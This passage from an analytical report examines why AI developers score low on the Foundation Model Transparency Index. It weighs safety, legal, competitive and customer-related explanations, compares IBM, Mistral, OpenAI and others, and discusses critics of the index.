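Aleph Alpha, a German developer that took part in 2024, said it could not give outsiders access to its training data because German copyright law required it to delete the data after use. That is a reason not to share the data, but a company can still describe it. Aleph Alpha earned at least six of the ten points for describing its data, as did only two other developers that year.

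Leading companies also cited safety, along with competitive concerns, as they became more secretive in the year after ChatGPT took off, according to Axios' *AI developers are failing on transparency, new index shows* (2023). Eight of the 13 companies disclosed in 2025 how they protect their models from theft, even though safety might justify silence on that subject. The eight include Anthropic and Google, which both cite security as a reason not to disclose other things. Safety also seems unlikely to explain silence about data workers' pay.

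### Lawsuits

If companies mainly feared lawsuits, they would disclose the least about copyrighted, private or illegal material in their training data and more about subjects that create no liability.

The first part of this explanation fits the scores well. Data access was one of the lowest-scoring areas in 2024, and Bommasani and colleagues attribute the low scores to the risk of liability if the data turns out to contain copyrighted works, private information or child sexual abuse material. Anthropic settled one copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion.

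The risk of copyright lawsuits does not explain several of the gaps. Companies disclosed very little about usage, but the number of queries a model handles has no obvious bearing on copyright. Only IBM and Writer gave a breakdown of training data by language that met the standard, though such a breakdown would be of little use to a plaintiff. Licensed data should be the safest kind to disclose, because the developer has permission to use it, yet only IBM named its suppliers. Confidentiality clauses and competition better explain why the others did not.

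Legal risk therefore explains the gap on copyright and access well, but not most of the others. Bommasani and colleagues see this risk as a perverse incentive that regulators could address by requiring disclosure of training data.

### Competition

Competition should matter most for the resources used to build the strongest models, which fits the finding that developers are most secretive about the models that probably took the most compute. Wan and colleagues also found that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, disclosed considerably less about upstream matters than other companies did, but slightly more about downstream ones.

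Google says it withholds its compute figures because they become revealing when combined with other facts, such as the number of parameters. This argument has some merit, since a rival that knew the number of operations and parameters could use the six-operations rule of thumb to estimate the amount of training data. With compute given to one significant figure, the estimate would be crude but might still be useful. An energy figure would similarly reveal something about compute, while wages would reveal much less.

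In 2023, Stanford CRFM accepted that disclosure could hurt companies competitively, but wanted them to justify that claim for each indicator. It called the argument a common refrain that companies also use about practices whose disclosure would not hurt them. It suggested that independent auditors could examine sensitive information under non-disclosure agreements, but did not consider audits a full substitute for public disclosure.

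Some of the information that companies stopped publishing has little obvious competitive value. In 2024, Meta listed the kinds of behavior it restricted in Llama 2, such as helping with crimes or giving unqualified medical advice. It published neither such a list nor a technical report for Llama 4. OpenAI described in some detail how it enforced its usage policies for GPT-4, but said much less for o3. Google published its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 late, which led British lawmakers to question whether it had kept its public commitments, according to Stanford HAI.

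Wan and colleagues connect this kind of decline with AI's shift from a research field to a commercial market. The shift may have made companies more secretive, or they may just be spending less time on documentation because they are in a hurry to release products.

Competition can also discourage a company from being the first to disclose. Stanford CRFM pointed out that a developer that reveals more about its model's risks than its rivals do could fare worse with investors or regulators. This may help explain why the five Forum members in the 2025 edition scored close together, from 31 to 46. Wan and colleagues think these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to stand out. OpenAI and Anthropic received the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, though there is no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

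A disclosure rule that applies to every company would remove much of the first-mover problem, and the index team recommends that policymakers consider such rules. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, is not neutral on this question because he co-wrote the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a role that Wan and colleagues disclose. They do not credit the Code with raising the 2025 scores, even though its signatories averaged 11.2 points more than the other companies.

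### Information that companies lack

In 2023, closed developers earned 43% of the points on downstream indicators, compared with 49% for open developers. Closed developers can track usage more easily, so they should have scored higher than open ones if missing information were the main problem.

This is only a rough test, because the downstream domain also covers things like usage policies and documentation. The explanation fits a narrower comparison less well. Five closed developers (AI21 Labs, Cohere, Google, Inflection and OpenAI) earned a point in 2023 for disclosing a possible way to monitor how people used their models, but none earned the point for publishing usage reports.

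The same problem arises with energy. Alibaba, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta and xAI said in 2025 that they train on their own computer clusters, so they should not have to depend on a cloud provider for their electricity figures. Of the six, only IBM disclosed how much energy its training used. Google is right that reporting standards are lacking, which makes figures hard to compare, but companies can still publish estimates, as IBM and Writer did.

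Since the 2025 edition gives points for acknowledging missing information, a company that answers the questions should lose few points for such gaps. Meta wrote its own report and could have explained that it can't track all use of Llama 4, because anyone can download and run the weights, yet it earned no points for usage data. Google, which runs Gemini itself, also earned none. Nor did Alibaba and DeepSeek, but the index team wrote their reports, so the two companies may never have said publicly what information they lacked.

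Slow internal clearance should lower large companies' scores most, but established technology firms average 41 and startups about 40 when xAI is counted as an established firm. Wan and colleagues report averages of 46.4 and 35.6, which would suggest that established firms do better, but the first figure seems to leave out xAI, which they list among those firms. Clearance may still delay individual answers, but IBM, which presumably has many lawyers and managers, scored 95.

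### IBM, Mistral and Midjourney

IBM earned all 34 upstream points in 2025, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. All three develop models commercially and face competitors, so industry-wide incentives can't explain the difference. Wan and colleagues conclude that organizational choice is a core factor, and Stanford HAI describes company priorities as the primary factor.

Wan and colleagues suggest that IBM chose differently partly because of its customers. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it may want to know about the training data and the safety tests. An ordinary chatbot user can do little with a list of data suppliers. IBM markets Granite accordingly, contrasting it with models "trained on pirated data". Some developers also told the team in 2024 that they took part because customers had asked about transparency.

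The scores support this account. The team counted a company as business-focused if it sold direct access to its model but had no consumer app on Google's Play Store. The four such companies (AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer) averaged 68, more than twice the average of the others. One company that declined to take part in 2025 had argued that this type of transparency was not appropriate for business-focused companies, but the top three scorers are all business-focused.

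But business customers can also get their information privately. Bommasani and colleagues note that companies selling to businesses tend to prioritize disclosure to customers, and some said they told customers much more than they could tell the public. Customer demand therefore better explains why IBM would have the answers ready than why it would publish them. AI21 Labs and Amazon also earned no upstream points in 2023, before companies wrote reports.

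Differences in who wrote the reports also complicate the 2025 comparison. IBM wrote its own report, while the index team wrote those for Mistral and Midjourney. Company-written reports averaged 54 points and team-written ones 25. All four business-focused companies wrote their own, which may explain part of their apparent lead. The following averages, calculated from the published scores, separate business focus from report authorship as far as is possible with 13 companies.

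| | Company wrote the report | Index team wrote the report |
|---|---|---|
| Business-focused | 68 (AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM, Writer) | None |
| Consumer-focused or mixed | 36 (Google, Meta, OpenAI) | 25 (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral, xAI) |

Among companies that wrote their own reports, the business-focused ones still scored almost twice as high as the others. Among companies that weren't business-focused, those that wrote their own reports scored 11 points higher than those that didn't. The groups are very small, but the customer explanation still fits the scores, and much of the gap between the two kinds of report seems to come from which types of company wrote their own.

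Wan and colleagues mainly attribute the gap to information that companies had not published before. For 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports scored a point, compared with 17% of the model indicators and 22% of the downstream ones. A company is unlikely to publish an organizational chart, for example, unless someone asks for it. Upstream scores for companies that did not write a report are therefore weak evidence of what those companies would disclose in one.

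The other possibility is that companies that decline to write a report are less open anyway. To test this, Wan and colleagues used the six indicators that depend on something the public can see for itself, such as open weights. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of these six points, and the others averaged 3.5. Every company earned two of the points, for its terms of use and its change log, so the whole difference comes from the other four, where the averages were 2.6 and 1.5. This explanation therefore probably accounts for more of the gap than the averages across all six suggest.

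Mistral's scores show how hard it is to separate a real loss of transparency from the effect of not writing a report. Mistral wrote a report in 2024 and earned 15 upstream points, seven of them apparently for saying that it used no outside data labor. In 2025 it wrote no report and earned no upstream points. It had also moved from an open model to a closed one, so some of the drop is surely real.

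IBM and OpenAI make a fairer comparison because both wrote reports on the same questions. OpenAI earned at most three upstream points to IBM's 34. This supports the team's view that companies have a real choice, but it doesn't show that incentives are unimportant. OpenAI has more of a technical lead to protect than IBM, and fewer customers who would ask where its data came from. Such pressures may explain much of the difference in scores if they vary by company, though they don't if every company faces them equally.

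### Criticism of the index

Some outside critics dispute the measure itself. In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) argued that the index misrepresents what it measures and is detrimental to recent progress in transparency. In their view, it assesses how well a company has documented a commercial product. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that builds open models, also published the critique. Nathan Lambert defines transparency as "openness in good faith", and he thought the index used a definition that suits technology companies.

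This criticism is partly right about the downstream indicators. Many of them concern usage policies, user interfaces and feedback channels, which a company with a product is more likely to have than a research project that releases a model and its data. But the criticism can't explain the upstream gaps. Open developers earned 53% of the upstream points in 2023 and closed developers only 9%, so the upstream indicators rewarded the kind of openness the critics wanted.

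The 2025 edition addresses one part of the criticism but reinforces another. Wan and colleagues now separate openness, which they define as public access to at least the model's weights, from transparency, which is public access to information. They thank Lambert for reviewing the new indicators. But they exclude nonprofit and academic developers, arguing that these groups' practices naturally differ from those of companies. The low averages for training data therefore describe only commercial developers and leave out some of the projects most likely to publish their data.

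Other commentary is more about why the gaps matter than what causes them. According to Stanford CRFM, Kevin Roose covered the first edition for *The New York Times* and Karen Hao covered it for *The Atlantic*, under the headline "We Don't Actually Know If AI Is Taking Over Everything". The team also drew on earlier work for its indicators, including Sasha Luccioni's research on carbon emissions and Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri's *Ghost Work*, a book about hidden data workers. Bommasani and colleagues cite the book when they warn that secrecy about wages may make it harder to hold companies accountable for exploiting workers.

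It is unclear whether disclosure would help those workers. Critics such as Monika Zalnieriute have accused technology companies of "transparency-washing", or using disclosure to distract from their power and avoid closer scrutiny. Stanford CRFM concedes that publishing information about workers and emissions may not improve working conditions or reduce emissions, and says governments should consider measures beyond disclosure. But it argues that outsiders need the information to judge a company's conduct or press for changes.

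Stanford CRFM also warned in 2023 that companies could game the index by saying that they do not share certain information and explaining why. Writer earned its usage points in 2025 in a similar way, but gave no reason for not sharing the information.
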